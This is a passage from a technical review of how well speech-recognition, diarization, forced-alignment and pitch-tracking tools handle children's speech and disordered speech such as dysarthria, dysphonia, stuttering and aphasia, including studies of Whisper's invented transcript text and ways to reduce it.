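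One likely obstacle was the imbalance in the training data, which contained 262 hours of women's speech and 158 hours of the main child, but less than 13 hours each of men and other children. Kunze and colleagues tried using the rare voices more often and the common ones less, adding men's speech from another collection, and changing how much each type of speaker influenced the training. None of this helped, and neither did larger versions of Whisper.

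They conclude that progress depends on more hand-labelled data. Their results only partly support this, because accuracy stopped rising after about 420 hours of training audio. More than 400 of the 669 hours came from a single British collection, so the extra hours may have added little variety. Recordings from many more families could still help, but the experiment didn't test that.

Another approach is to pre-train an encoder on audio from recorders worn by children. BabyHuBERT, a 2025 model, was trained on such recordings in several languages. *ChildVox* tested it on sorting the sounds of infants and young children into crying, laughing, speech-like syllables, other vocal sounds and unusable clips. Its average F-score was 72% on the larger of two collections and 67% on the smaller, compared with 64% and 59% for Whisper's large encoder. An encoder that represents babble better ought to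 help software find a babbling child, but *ChildVox* didn't include BabyHuBERT in its diarization tests.

Recording quality also affects accuracy. In a laboratory test, Peurey and colleagues played the same ten minutes of audio to two cheap recorders that looked identical. The Voice Type Classifier scored 45% on one device's recording and 68% on the other's, and the second device cost less. Echo and background noise lowered accuracy for adult voices. Having siblings made little difference to how well the classifier found the main child (60% with siblings, 62% without), though the comparison covered only 38 children.

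Across seven sets of recordings, the classifier's results had a median correlation of 0.75 with human annotations, about the same as LENA's 0.77. The classifier's higher F-score therefore doesn't necessarily lead to better totals.

### Toddlers, therapists and general-purpose software

Small children's voices cause trouble even in recordings of a single structured activity, which should be easier than recordings of a whole day at home. *Automated Pronunciation Evaluation for Korean Toddler Speech* (Woodbridge and Suh, 2026) tested three diarization programs on recordings of children aged two to five repeating words after a caregiver, usually into a phone, tablet or laptop. Nearly all the caregivers were women, and many used *aegyo*, an affectionate, high-pitched style that resembles a toddler's voice.

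| Program | Correct number of speakers (%, 53 recordings) | DER (%, 34 two-speaker recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| SortFormer | 88.7 | 33.0 |
| pyannote | 62.3 | 154.4 |
| SpeechBrain | 43.4 | 136.2 |

Pyannote and SpeechBrain both cluster embeddings, while SortFormer is an end-to-end model. Training such a model requires a rule for assigning the labels "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", which are otherwise arbitrary. SortFormer numbers people in the order in which they first speak. Woodbridge and Suh credit this design for SortFormer's better results, but the programs also differ in their training data and in other ways, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

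They attribute the other two programs' errors to the similarity between the children's and caregivers' voices. This can't be the whole explanation, because missed speech and confusion together can't exceed 100% of the true speech time, so at least 54 points of pyannote's error must be false alarm. The human annotator marked the start and end of each word, and the recordings contain background conversation and stray questions. Some of the "false" speech may therefore have been real but unlabelled speech, or short pauses that the programs treated as part of a turn. The results show that pyannote and SpeechBrain were unsuitable for this task as scored, but not how often they mistook a mother for her child.

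*Accuracy of Automatic Processing of Speech-Language Pathologist and Child Talk* (Chaparro-Moreno, Gonzalez Villasanti and colleagues, 2024) tested a program called IDEAS on 45 school speech therapy sessions with 27 therapists and 56 children. The program divides a recording by speaker, transcribes it and counts features such as adjectives and conjunctions. Its speaker labels were highly accurate for therapists but less so for children. Nine of its ten language measures for therapists met the study's accuracy criteria, but none of its measures for children did. Some sessions must have included more than one child, which makes the task harder than separating one child from one adult.

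Models trained on child–adult conversations do better than general-purpose programs. *ChildVox* trained diarization models on two collections, using four existing speech encoders. In one collection, researchers used Zoom to record parents and children interacting at home or in other everyday settings. Most of the children are autistic and minimally verbal. Whisper's large encoder had the lowest diarization error rate on these recordings, 17.7%, about the same as the adult counselling baseline. The smallest Whisper encoder tested had an error rate of 24.2%. So software can separate a child's voice from a parent's even when the child doesn't speak in sentences.

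On the other collection, the autism interviews, the same large encoder had an error rate of 42.5%. Xu and colleagues got 18.4% on these interviews with a model built on the same version of Whisper. The two projects trained and tested their models differently, and they also used different labels. *ChildVox* used the original human annotations, while Xu and colleagues removed the silence at the edges of each utterance and any pause longer than 0.3 seconds, and left out overlapping speech. Comparing only the two percentages would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between the models.

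### Writing the words and the speakers together

Xu and colleagues built a joint model to try to stop mistakes in one step from causing mistakes in the next. They modified Whisper to output a start time, the speaker's role (child or adult), the words and an end time for each utterance. They also attached a small network to the encoder to classify each frame as child, adult or silence. Training minimises the sum of two errors, one for the written output and one for the frame labels, so the encoder has to represent both the words and who is speaking.

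The extra network matters because ordinary recognition training does little to preserve information about the speaker, since a recognizer should write "pig" whoever says it. Without the extra network, child and adult voices were harder to tell apart in the large Whisper model's encoder than in the small one's.

Two rules control the output. The model can't place a start or end time in the middle of a stretch that the extra network classifies as silence, and it must produce the parts of each utterance in the correct order. The small version needs the second rule, because without it 46.6% of its outputs on the interviews lacked a required time or speaker label.

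Xu and colleagues compared the joint model with two chains of separate steps. The table gives results for the large version of Whisper, in per cent. Multi-talker WER counts words assigned to the wrong speaker as errors, and the attribution column shows those errors alone.

| Recordings and method | Multi-talker WER | Attribution errors | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play, diarization first | 38.8 | 1.6 | 36.4 |
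| Play, recognition first | 47.5 | 5.7 | 67.4 |
| Play, joint model | 34.3 | 2.1 | 42.6 |
| Interviews, diarization first | 29.7 | 1.0 | 19.2 |
| Interviews, recognition first | 27.0 | 4.6 | 36.7 |
| Interviews, joint model | 21.7 | 1.1 | 18.4 |

The joint model had the lowest multi-talker error rate on both collections, but on the play recordings it was worse than the separate diarization program at finding when each person spoke. Xu and colleagues think noise and inconsistent labels in those recordings make it hard to place exact boundaries. The joint model is the better choice for a researcher who needs the words, while the separate program may be better for one who only wants to measure talking time in a noisy playroom.

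For both children and adults, error rates were about four to six percentage points lower than with the better of the two chains, but the relative improvement was much larger for adults. In the interviews, the adults' error rate fell by 40% and the children's by 13%, to 35.0%. Recognizing the child's words is now a larger problem than labeling the speakers, since only about one word in a hundred in the interviews was assigned to the wrong person.

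Xu and colleagues grouped the sessions by autism severity, using a ten-point score from the autism assessment on which a higher number means more severe symptoms. Among children aged eight or younger, the multi-talker error rate was 33.3% for scores of 1 to 3 and 42.0% for scores of 6 to 10. Among older children, the rates were 32.8% and 38.8%. Age made much less difference than severity. Since attribution errors are rare in these interviews, most of the gap between severity groups probably comes from wrong or missing words. The high-severity groups contain only 42 sessions, and the study didn't examine which features of the children's speech caused the errors.

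### Patients with dysarthria or dysphonia

None of these studies tested adults with dysarthria or dysphonia, so any prediction for them must rest on how the methods work. A weak voice may fall below the speech-detection threshold. Long pauses would break the patient's turns into short pieces, which give less reliable embeddings. If the voice changes from hoarse to almost normal within a session, clustering might split the patient into two speakers. But a very hoarse voice may differ so much from the clinician's that the two are easier to separate than two healthy voices.

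These effects could partly cancel out, and the balance may differ between patients. A clinic can check by labelling a few of its own sessions by hand and calculating how much of the patient's speech the tool misses or assigns to another speaker.

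## Can the tools find where speech, words and sounds begin and end?

Clinicians need timings to measure speaking rate, pauses or the sharpness of a consonant, but even a transcript with the right words and speakers lacks them. Three kinds of software supply them. Voice activity detection finds the speech in a recording. Endpointing detects in real time when someone has finished talking. Forced alignment, the most studied of the three, matches a transcript to the audio. It works well on healthy adults and fairly well on healthy children repeating sentences in a quiet room, but it can fail badly when the speaker says something that isn't in the transcript.

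### Detecting speech and its end

The simplest voice activity detectors label sound as speech when it is louder than the background by a set amount, say 10 decibels. Such a detector would always detect a clinician who speaks 25 decibels above the hum of the room. If a patient with Parkinson's disease started a sentence at 15 decibels above the hum and faded to 8, it would discard the last words. Newer detectors use neural networks, which can reject loud noises such as a slammed door, but a network trained on healthy adults may still miss a breathy voice with weak harmonics. This is a prediction, because direct tests on dysarthric or dysphonic voices are hard to find.

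The detector's settings also determine which pauses are kept. The counselling system joins neighboring stretches of speech, which removes the short pauses that a study of hesitation would need.

Endpointing usually relies on a time limit on silence. If a voice assistant stops listening after 0.7 seconds of silence and a person pauses for a second between "call" and "my daughter", the assistant receives only "call". Lea and colleagues surveyed 61 people who stutter, and many reported that speech recognition systems cut them off. Retuning the endpointing on recordings from people who stutter reduced these cut-offs by 79%. A longer limit makes every user wait longer for a reply, which is annoying in a voice assistant but matters little in a speech test. A test that keeps the short limit could record a slow answer as an incomplete one.

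### Fitting a transcript to the audio

Marking every sound by hand can take up to 400 times as long as the recording, according to *A Tunable Forced Alignment System Based on Deep Learning* (Kadambi, Mahr and colleagues, 2025). Their aligner, like most, has three steps. A pronunciation dictionary turns the transcript into a sequence of sounds. An acoustic model then estimates how probable each sound is for every 10 milliseconds (ms) of audio. Finally, a search finds the most probable path through the sounds in order, without skipping any.

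Suppose the transcript is "so", which has two sounds, and the audio has six frames of 10 ms:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "s" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of "o" | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If "s" ends after the third frame, the path has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.22. The probability is 0.11 if "s" ends one frame earlier and 0.06 if it ends one frame later, so the aligner puts the boundary after frame 3.

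Now suppose a child leaves out the "s" and says "oh". The probability of "o" is 0.8 in the first frame and 0.9 in the others, and the probability of "s" in the first frame is 0.02. A path with "o" throughout would have a probability of 0.47, but the search can't use it because the transcript contains an "s". The best permitted path assigns the first frame to "s" and has a probability of 0.012, so the output lists an "s" that the child never said. Many aligners divide each sound into three stages of at least one frame each, so the false "s" would take up 30 ms that belongs to the neighboring sounds.

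Researchers can use the low probability to find bad alignments. The Montreal Forced Aligner, the most widely used tool of this kind, reports quality measures for each utterance to help with this. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues say in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (2026) that a missing word or wrong pronunciation often causes only local errors but sometimes ruins the alignment.

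This matters for pronunciation scores like the one Singh and colleagues calculated for schoolchildren, which judge each sound only within the segment the aligner chose. Cao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Segmentation-Free Goodness of Pronunciation*, point out that this method accounts for substituted sounds but not for dropped or added ones. Their alternative sums the probabilities of all possible alignments, so the score doesn't depend on a single pair of boundaries. It compares the correct sequence with sequences in which the sound is replaced, missing or accompanied by an extra one.

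McAuliffe and colleagues found that the Montreal aligner's boundaries between sounds were off by an average of 12.1 ms on adults reading sentences and 13.9 ms on adults in conversation. WhisperX's word start times were off by about 110 ms. An error of that size hardly affects words per minute, but it makes short pauses between words impossible to measure.

### Healthy children

Mahr, Berisha and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Forced-Alignment Algorithms on Children's Speech*, tested five aligners on 42 typically developing children aged three to six. The aligners had learned from adults. The children repeated words and sentences in a sound-treated room, and two trained assistants corrected the boundaries of about 34,000 sounds by hand. The researchers counted a sound as found if the aligner's interval contained the midpoint of the hand-marked one. These are the percentages found:

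| Aligner | All sounds | Vowels | Fricatives (such as "s") | Plosives (such as "p") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, adapted to each speaker | 87 | 90 | 86 | 85 |
| Montreal, without adaptation | 79 | 87 | 75 | 75 |
| Kaldi | 77 | 81 | 75 | 75 |
| Penn Phonetics Lab | 69 | 76 | 62 | 62 |
| Prosodylab | 63 | 77 | 60 | 51 |

Speaker adaptation, which adjusts the model to each voice, added eight points, probably because it compensates for some of the difference between children and adults. The two assistants both aligned the speech of four of the children, and they agreed on 85–96% of the sounds, depending on the child. The best aligner agreed with them on 70–89%.

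Its accuracy on fricatives rose with age, while its accuracy on vowels didn't change. Children learn many fricatives late, and Mahr and colleagues note that adult training data doesn't include common childhood substitutions. Kaldi's median error in locating the start of a sound was 20 ms, but its mean error was 63 ms, because when it misplaces one word, it also misplaces the words after it.

The 87% doesn't measure how well the aligner handles sounds that a child drops. Kadambi and colleagues, who used the same recordings, explain that the assistants kept every expected sound in the reference and never relabeled one. If a child left a consonant out of "animal", the reference still contained that consonant.

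Automatic boundaries are somewhat more accurate for older children. Cai and Benders (2025), in *ASR-based segmentation for the analysis of larger child-speech datasets*, ran the Montreal aligner on vowels spoken by 110 Australian children aged 4 to 11. Its boundaries differed from an annotator's by 15.4 ms on average at age 4 and 12.2 ms at age 11, while two people working independently differed by about 7 ms. These figures understate the aligner's error, because the annotator started from its boundaries and had already removed utterances with speech errors. The averages also leave out vowels that the aligner failed to find. When an adult's voice or the starting beep overlapped the child's speech, the aligner often misplaced the whole utterance.

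In conversation, the errors can be much larger. Tran, Tinkler and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Disfluency in Children's Speech*, recorded 26 children, aged about five to eight, explaining tasks such as brushing their teeth. In the three conversations they also aligned by hand, the automatic word boundaries were off by an average of 300 ms, or 95 ms without a few words at the edges of turns or under loud noise. Three conversations are weak evidence, but the aligner had already been trained on about 90 hours of children's speech, so training on children's speech doesn't by itself make conversation easy to align.

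### What training on children adds

Kadambi and colleagues trained a neural aligner on the hand-corrected boundaries of Mahr and colleagues' 42 children, leaving out each child in turn for testing. It found 95.1% of the sounds, compared with 86.8% for the best version of the Montreal aligner, which they had adapted to the children's recordings but not to the hand-corrected boundaries. On the four children whose speech both assistants had aligned, it scored 93.2%, almost the same as the assistants' agreement with each other (93.6%). The neural aligner needed about 13 minutes of hand-aligned speech to match the Montreal aligner and 45 to 60 minutes to beat it clearly.

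However, the children had all repeated items from the same set of 98 words and sentences. Kadambi and colleagues also tested the aligner on items that weren't in its training data. The median error at the start of a sound was 11.7 ms, barely better than the Montreal aligner's 12.3 ms. The difference was larger at the end of a sound, 12.8 ms against 19.1 ms. The trained aligner also found fewer sounds than the Montreal versions. This test had only 80 recordings, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from familiar sentences. A clinic that always uses the same word list could still benefit from such training.

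Children in speech therapy often stretch the sound they are practising, as in "rrrrabbit", which poses another problem for alignment tools. Benway, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Ratings Predict Speech Inversion Articulatory Kinematics in Childhood Speech Sound Disorders*, adapted the Montreal aligner to such recordings. They report that this improved the alignment of the practised sound but give no figure. They also excluded 1,972 of 17,083 recordings because of problems that would have disrupted alignment, such as unusable audio, a wrong transcript or a missing target sound. Dropping a sound is a common error in preschool children with speech sound disorders, so a study that relies on alignment may have to leave out some errors that clinicians care about.

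Christodoulidou, Tanner and colleagues (2025) recorded 275 Scottish children and found that correcting WhisperX's transcripts by hand before alignment gave better vowel measurements (*A semi-automatic pipeline for transcribing and segmenting child speech*).

### Disordered speech

Dysarthria seems to cause only moderate alignment errors when the speaker reads a known text. Mathad, Liss and colleagues (2022), in *Consonant-Vowel Transition Models Based on Deep Learning for Objective Evaluation of Articulation*, corrected the Montreal aligner's boundaries in recordings of five sentences read by 80 adults, 75 of whom had Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease, ataxia or ALS. The average error was 22.5 ms, not much more than the 19 ms for English speakers with a Mandarin or Spanish accent. But the standard deviation was 28.5 ms, so some boundaries must have been far off. The speakers with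 the most severe dysarthria are the most likely source of the large errors, since their sounds match the acoustic model worst.

Even moderate boundary errors can affect a measure that compares neighboring sounds. Saxon, Tripathi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimation of Hypernasality in Dysarthria with Acoustic Model Likelihood Features*, estimate how much air escapes through a patient's nose by testing whether each voiced sound resembles nasal or non-nasal speech. In one of their sentences, which begins "Much more money must be donated", if the aligner starts the "d" in "donated" too late, the segment may include part of the vowel and the "n" after it, which would make the "d" seem more nasal than it was.

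Dysphonia can make alignment less accurate even when the speaker forms words normally. *Automatic Forced Aligner Accuracy in Typical and AdLD Speakers* tested the Montreal aligner on people with adductor laryngeal dystonia, in which spasms squeeze the vocal folds together and make the voice strained and broken. Its boundaries were off by an average of 30.8 ms for these speakers and 1.6 ms for typical speakers. The 1.6 ms error is far smaller than in other studies of the aligner, possibly because the reviewers moved only boundaries that were clearly wrong, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either figure. The standard deviation for the patients was 100.6 ms, so a small share of very large errors probably accounts for much of their average.

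The tools also have trouble with short words. In *Automation of Language Sample Analysis*, human judges listened to the segments that an automatic system had assigned to individual words. For speakers without cognitive impairment, 93.7% of the segments contained all or part of the right word, compared with 85.2% for those with it. Most of the gap came from one-syllable words, where the rates were 90.6% and 78.7%.

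Repetitions and false starts cause alignment errors if the transcript omits them. If a person says "b-b-but I went" and the transcript reads "but I went", the aligner has to assign the extra sounds to "but", to a neighboring word or to silence. Tran and colleagues found that about 10% of the children's words belonged to repetitions or abandoned phrases, compared with 6% in adult telephone calls. They wrote out the fragments, which gives an aligner something to match, but an automatic transcript that tidies speech removes them.

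### Pitch and voicing in hoarse voices

Measures of voice quality often need even finer boundaries, because they depend on each vibration of the vocal folds. A typical pitch tracker compares a short stretch of sound with copies of itself shifted by a few milliseconds, and takes the shift that gives the best match as the length of one vibration. If the correlation at that shift is above a threshold, the program labels the stretch as voiced. Otherwise it reports no pitch.

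In Praat, which phoneticians use widely, the standard voicing threshold has long been 0.45. The harmonics-to-noise ratio depends on the same correlation, r, because the ratio of regular to noisy energy is r / (1 − r). The Italian woman with dysphonia described earlier had a ratio of 1.3 decibels, which corresponds to an r of about 0.57, compared with 0.94 for the 12.2 decibels typical of other women. Her voice is therefore close to the threshold on average, and a tracker would probably label its roughest moments as voiceless.

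Jitter measures how much the length of the cycles varies:

jitter = average difference between neighboring cycles / average cycle length

Suppose a rough voice alternates between cycles of 4.5 and 5.5 ms. Neighboring cycles differ by 1 ms and the average cycle is 5 ms, so jitter is 20%. But the pattern repeats exactly every 10 ms. If the pitch tracker treats each pair of cycles as one, it gives a pitch of 100 Hz instead of 200 Hz and a jitter of zero, which makes a severely irregular voice appear perfectly steady. Shimmer, which compares the loudness of neighboring cycles, has the same weakness.

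Programs often skip cycles they can't match, which leaves only the steadier parts of the voice. A very hoarse patient can then get a lower jitter value than a mildly hoarse one. Clinicians should check the marked cycles against the sound wave before relying on jitter. They could instead use a measure such as cepstral peak prominence, which estimates how clearly the harmonics stand out and doesn't require marking individual cycles.

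A high voice alone is less of a problem than hoarseness. Tran and colleagues compared three pitch trackers on children's speech and found no significant difference between them. In 150 frames they checked by hand, the tracker they chose was within 6.7% of the human measurement. But it detected no pitch for about 1,100 words.

### A score that improved with worse boundaries

Mathad and colleagues used forced alignment to measure how precisely people pronounce consonants. They trained a neural network to identify a consonant from the 160 ms of sound around the start of the following vowel, using 100 hours of healthy adults reading aloud. In a patient's recording, the aligner finds the start of the vowel, and the transcript gives the intended consonant. The score uses the same ratio of probabilities as Singh and colleagues' pronunciation score, but without the logarithm, so its maximum is 1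 instead of 0. A linear model then predicts human ratings from each speaker's average scores for the 20 consonants. For dysarthria, 14 speech-language pathologists rated how precise the articulation was.

The researchers calculated the scores twice, once with the aligner's boundaries and once with hand-corrected ones. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the ratings:

| Speakers | What listeners rated | Average alignment error (ms) | Hand-corrected | Automatic |
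|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, mostly with dysarthria | Articulatory precision | 22.5 | 0.766 | 0.836 |
| Children with cleft palate | Acceptability of speech | 32.9 | 0.707 | 0.712 |
| Mandarin speakers | Strength of accent | 18.9 | 0.824 | 0.868 |
| Spanish speakers | Strength of accent | 18.8 | 0.605 | 0.802 |

The automatic boundaries gave a higher correlation in every group, though only barely for cleft palate. Mathad and colleagues think this is probably because alignment errors grow with severity. When the aligner misplaces a vowel, the network gets the wrong 160 ms of sound and usually gives the intended consonant a low probability. A patient with severe dysarthria then loses points for both imprecise consonants and bad boundaries.

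Adding a second measure of severity can raise the correlation with severity considerably. If two measures each correlate with severity at 0.7 and their errors are unrelated, their average correlates with it at (2 × 0.7) / √(2 + 2 × 0.49), or about 0.81. Misalignment could be the second measure here.

Mathad and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the results from the four groups don't clearly support it. The children with cleft palate had the largest alignment errors and gained almost nothing, while the Spanish speakers had the smallest errors and gained the most. The explanation could still be right, because the size of the errors matters less than whether they increase with the ratings within each group. With only 30 Spanish speakers, chance could also account for part of the difference.

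If the explanation is right, long pauses, repeated words, a hoarse voice or a noisy room could lower the score by disturbing the aligner, even when the consonants are precise. A patient who learned to pause less might appear to articulate better without any change in their consonants, and a more accurate aligner could change everyone's scores. The automatic version may still be useful for ranking patients by overall severity, as recognition errors can be. The hand-corrected version is the better guide to whether a patient needs to practise consonants, despite its lower correlation.

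## Does a transcript keep the errors an assessor needs to count?

In a naming test, a six-year-old looks at a picture and says "wabbit", and the recognizer writes "rabbit". The correction would help someone dictating a story, but it removes the evidence a pathologist needs to tell whether the child can say "r". The child got two of the word's three consonant sounds right, or 67%, but a program that scores the transcript reports 100%. Neither forced alignment nor the word error rate against the intended word would reveal the error.

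### Two correct transcripts of one recording

Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, distinguish two kinds of reference transcript. An intended transcript gives the speaker's message without the disfluencies (hesitations, repetitions and false starts), which suits dictation and voice commands. Therapists need a verbatim transcript, which keeps the disfluencies. Toyin and colleagues found only one earlier study at the main speech conferences of 2020–2025 that scored recognizers against both.

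They ran 11 recognizers on 3,430 recordings from interviews with people who stutter. These are the word error rates of five of them, in per cent:

| Recognizer | Against intended words | Against verbatim words |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9 | 22.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1 | 25.0 |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.8 | 28.3 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | 25.6 | 25.5 |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4 | 17.2 |

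Canary is the best choice for dictation, and NVIDIA CTC is the best for a therapist, though it ranked fifth of the 11 on intended words. Canary, Whisper and the Transducer choose each piece of text partly from the text before it, which makes them less likely to write repetitions such as "the the the". NVIDIA CTC and FastConformer use CTC (connectionist temporal classification), which labels each short frame of audio mostly from the sound alone. Toyin and colleagues conclude that a model's design pushes it toward one kind of transcript, and the NVIDIA models' shared training data supports this conclusion. But FastConformer did equally well on both references, as did wav2vec 2.0, which also uses CTC. CTC seems to remove much of the bias toward tidy text, but it doesn't guarantee a faithful transcript. When one speaker said "the th the th th therapy", NVIDIA CTC wrote "the ta the ta they they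 a rapi".

### How training teaches a model to tidy

People who caption videos usually leave out "um" and write a repeated word once. If the speaker says "I I um want to go" and the caption reads "I want to go", training penalizes the model for writing the extra words. Other captions keep everything, so a model trained on both kinds gets conflicting examples of what to write.

In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) trained copies of Whisper on different mixtures of verbatim and tidy transcripts. When between 15% and 85% of the transcripts were verbatim, the models sometimes wrote a disfluency and sometimes left it out. When 10% were verbatim, the F-score for finding disfluencies was only 2%.

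However, Whisper can evidently detect many hesitations that it normally leaves out. Wagner and colleagues added a few codes that set the style of its transcripts, and trained only those codes. The F-score rose from 12% to 53% in English and from 10% to 79% in German.

Speech recognizers favor likely words, so mispronunciations such as "wabbit" disappear from the transcript and "goat" can become "coat". A separate language model that corrects the transcript afterwards can remove more of the speaker's errors.

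Commercial services differ in what they remove. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them on transcripts collected in October 2023. By default, Amazon kept filler words and word fragments, which most of the others dropped, while Whisper sometimes removed repeated words. One speaker with aphasia said, "H- he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball." A tidy version reads "He wanted to, they were having a ball", which leaves out five of the 13 words and fragments, including a failed first attempt at the phrase. If a clinic switched services between two visits, a patient could seem to hesitate less even if their speech hadn't changed.

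### Words that nobody said

Recognizers also add words. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper twice on 13,140 short recordings of 437 people, with and without aphasia, telling stories, describing pictures or talking about their lives. The runs were about a month apart for the control group and five days apart for the people with aphasia. If the two transcripts of a recording differed by several words and Whisper's output was longer than what the person said, the researchers checked the recording by hand.

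They found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true rate may be higher, because this method misses any invention that Whisper repeated word for word. About 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful, including violent scenes, made-up names or illnesses, and website links. After one speaker mentioned a doctor's appointment, Whisper added "you got quite a handicap". It also added "Thank you for watching!" to the end of a Cinderella retelling.

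Transcripts contained more hallucinations for people whose recordings had a larger share of silence, and long pauses are a common symptom of aphasia. In this study, recordings of people with aphasia averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words, compared with 7.8 seconds and 16 words for the control group.

Invented words hardly affect an average word error rate. If each of the 187 recordings had ten of them, the overall rate would rise by about one percentage point. But ten extra words would almost double the length of one patient's 12-word utterance, and they would look like fluent speech from someone whose fluency is being assessed.

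Audio without speech causes far more trouble. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper large-v3 301,317 such recordings, and it wrote text for 40.3% of them. That slightly overstates the problem, because some outputs, such as "meow", may have described a real sound. But "thank you" made up a quarter of the invented outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth, which suggests that the training data included video captions. In a smaller test with clips of fixed length, Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of 30-second clips. Very short clips are therefore risky, and a diarization program could produce many of them when it splits up a recording of a play session.

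Removing non-speech audio before transcription greatly reduces errors. Barański and colleagues added noises before and after recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly, which raised the word error rate to 104.8%. A good voice activity detector lowered it to 8.0%, and deleting repeated loops and known invented phrases as well brought it to 6.5%. But a detector can also discard a patient's weak voice, and the phrase filter has to keep "thank you", the most common invented phrase, because people do say it.

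Newer recognizers have the same weakness. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR, the model behind the winning word-track entries in the Pasketti challenge, wrote text for 25.2% of a set of noise files. Two other recent recognizers did so for 25.2% and 29.3% of the files, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own model.

### Quieter models and the speech they delete

Several teams have tried to reduce Whisper's hallucinations by modifying the model itself. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80% fewer hallucinations on non-speech without loss of accuracy on speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted the encoder's internal signals while the model was running. This cut the share of non-speech recordings for which Whisper large-v3 wrote text from 86.9% to 27.3%, but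 slightly increased errors on speech.

In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) removed the part of the decoder's internal signal that they had linked to hallucination, but only when Whisper had already rated a clip as likely to contain no speech. The average hallucination rate fell from 31.3% to 3.7%. However, Whisper also discarded between 0.4% and 10% of real speech recordings, depending on the model's size and the test set. These were recordings of people reading audiobooks aloud. Whisper would probably discard more recordings of a patient with a breathy voice, though the study didn't test this.

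*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) shows that a low hallucination rate can be misleading. A version of Whisper adapted to Malay, whose training included non-speech audio, wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for Whisper large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for a standard model. An assessor of stuttering has to count repetitions, and the adapted model wrote nothing at all for 58.0% of clips with repeated speech.

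As a remedy, Zolkepli trained models on both silent clips with empty transcripts and synthetic recordings in which a voice really says "thank you for watching" and similar phrases. The best model recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases and wrote words for only one of 42 silent clips (2.4%). On real recordings without voices, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%.

### Recognizers built to write every "um"

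In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) fine-tuned Whisper on meetings and podcasts with transcripts that keep the fillers. The word error rate against verbatim transcripts of other meetings fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. They also ran the model on the aphasia recordings in which Koenecke and colleagues had found hallucinations. It produced no harmful text but got stuck repeating words on ten recordings. They fixed this by deleting any word shorter than 50 milliseconds.

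That test favors CrisperWhisper because it used recordings on which Whisper had already failed. CrisperWhisper might invent text in other recordings, and measuring how often would require running it on all 13,140.

In their 2026 study, Wagner and colleagues compared six recognizers, including their own, on English recordings with marked disfluencies. The table gives F-scores in per cent for five of them:

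| Recognizer | All disfluencies | Repetitions | Broken-off words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 12.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| CrisperWhisper | 73.2 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| AssemblyAI | 85.8 | 84.8 | 17.0 |
| Reverb | 86.3 | 86.5 | 33.5 |
| Whisper with style codes, fine-tuned | 90.7 | 87.2 | 43.2 |

All the models still have trouble with broken-off words. CrisperWhisper scored zero on them partly because the measure requires a hyphen at the break. It did write something in 73.2% of those places. The test recordings also aren't from patients, whose disfluencies may be longer and less regular.

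None of these models would help an assessor count a child's "wabbit" for "rabbit" as an error. Their training transcripts mark fillers, repetitions, broken-off words and noises such as coughs, but they spell complete words normally, however the speaker pronounced them.

### Aphasia

Aphasia combines most of these problems, since its symptoms include pauses, wrong words, invented words and unfinished sentences. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech*, Barberis, De Clercq and colleagues (2024) asked Dutch speakers to describe a picture at home. They had adapted their recognizer to nine hours of speech from healthy older people. Its word error rate was 24.5% for 45 people with aphasia and 12.0% for 29 people without it. Individual rates for people with aphasia ranged from 1.3% to 54.9% and tended to be higher when the aphasia was more severe (a correlation of 0.48).

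Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 38.4% and 25.0% on the same two groups. The comparison favors the Dutch recognizer, because annotators made the reference transcripts by correcting its output. Still, the difference between people with and without aphasia was about the same for both, at 12.5 percentage points for the Dutch recognizer and 13.4 for Whisper. Some people with aphasia also have dysarthria, so aphasia may not account for all of the difference.

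The English results are better. Mei and colleagues tested six services, which had word error rates of 12% to 17% for people with aphasia, six to ten points higher than for the control group. These rates pool all the words, so people who talk more count for more. Averaging over recordings instead raises the rates by four to nine points. The researchers had to choose a continuous-speech setting for Microsoft's service because the default stopped transcribing during long pauses.

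*Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a benchmark by Kollapally and Akers in which the best of four recognizers had a median error rate of about 21%. All four transcribed too few verbs. This could mislead a clinician, because some people with aphasia lose verbs more than nouns. Suppose a patient says 20 nouns and ten verbs, and the recognizer drops three of the verbs. The ratio of nouns to verbs rises from 2.0 to 2.9, and the patient seems to have more trouble with verbs than they do.

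In Barberis and colleagues' study, the speech recognizer saved typing, but annotators still had to correct each transcript and mark wrong words, invented words and grammatical mistakes by hand. Transcription and analysis took 16.6 minutes per person with aphasia, for recordings that averaged under two minutes.

### Asking a model for the diagnosis

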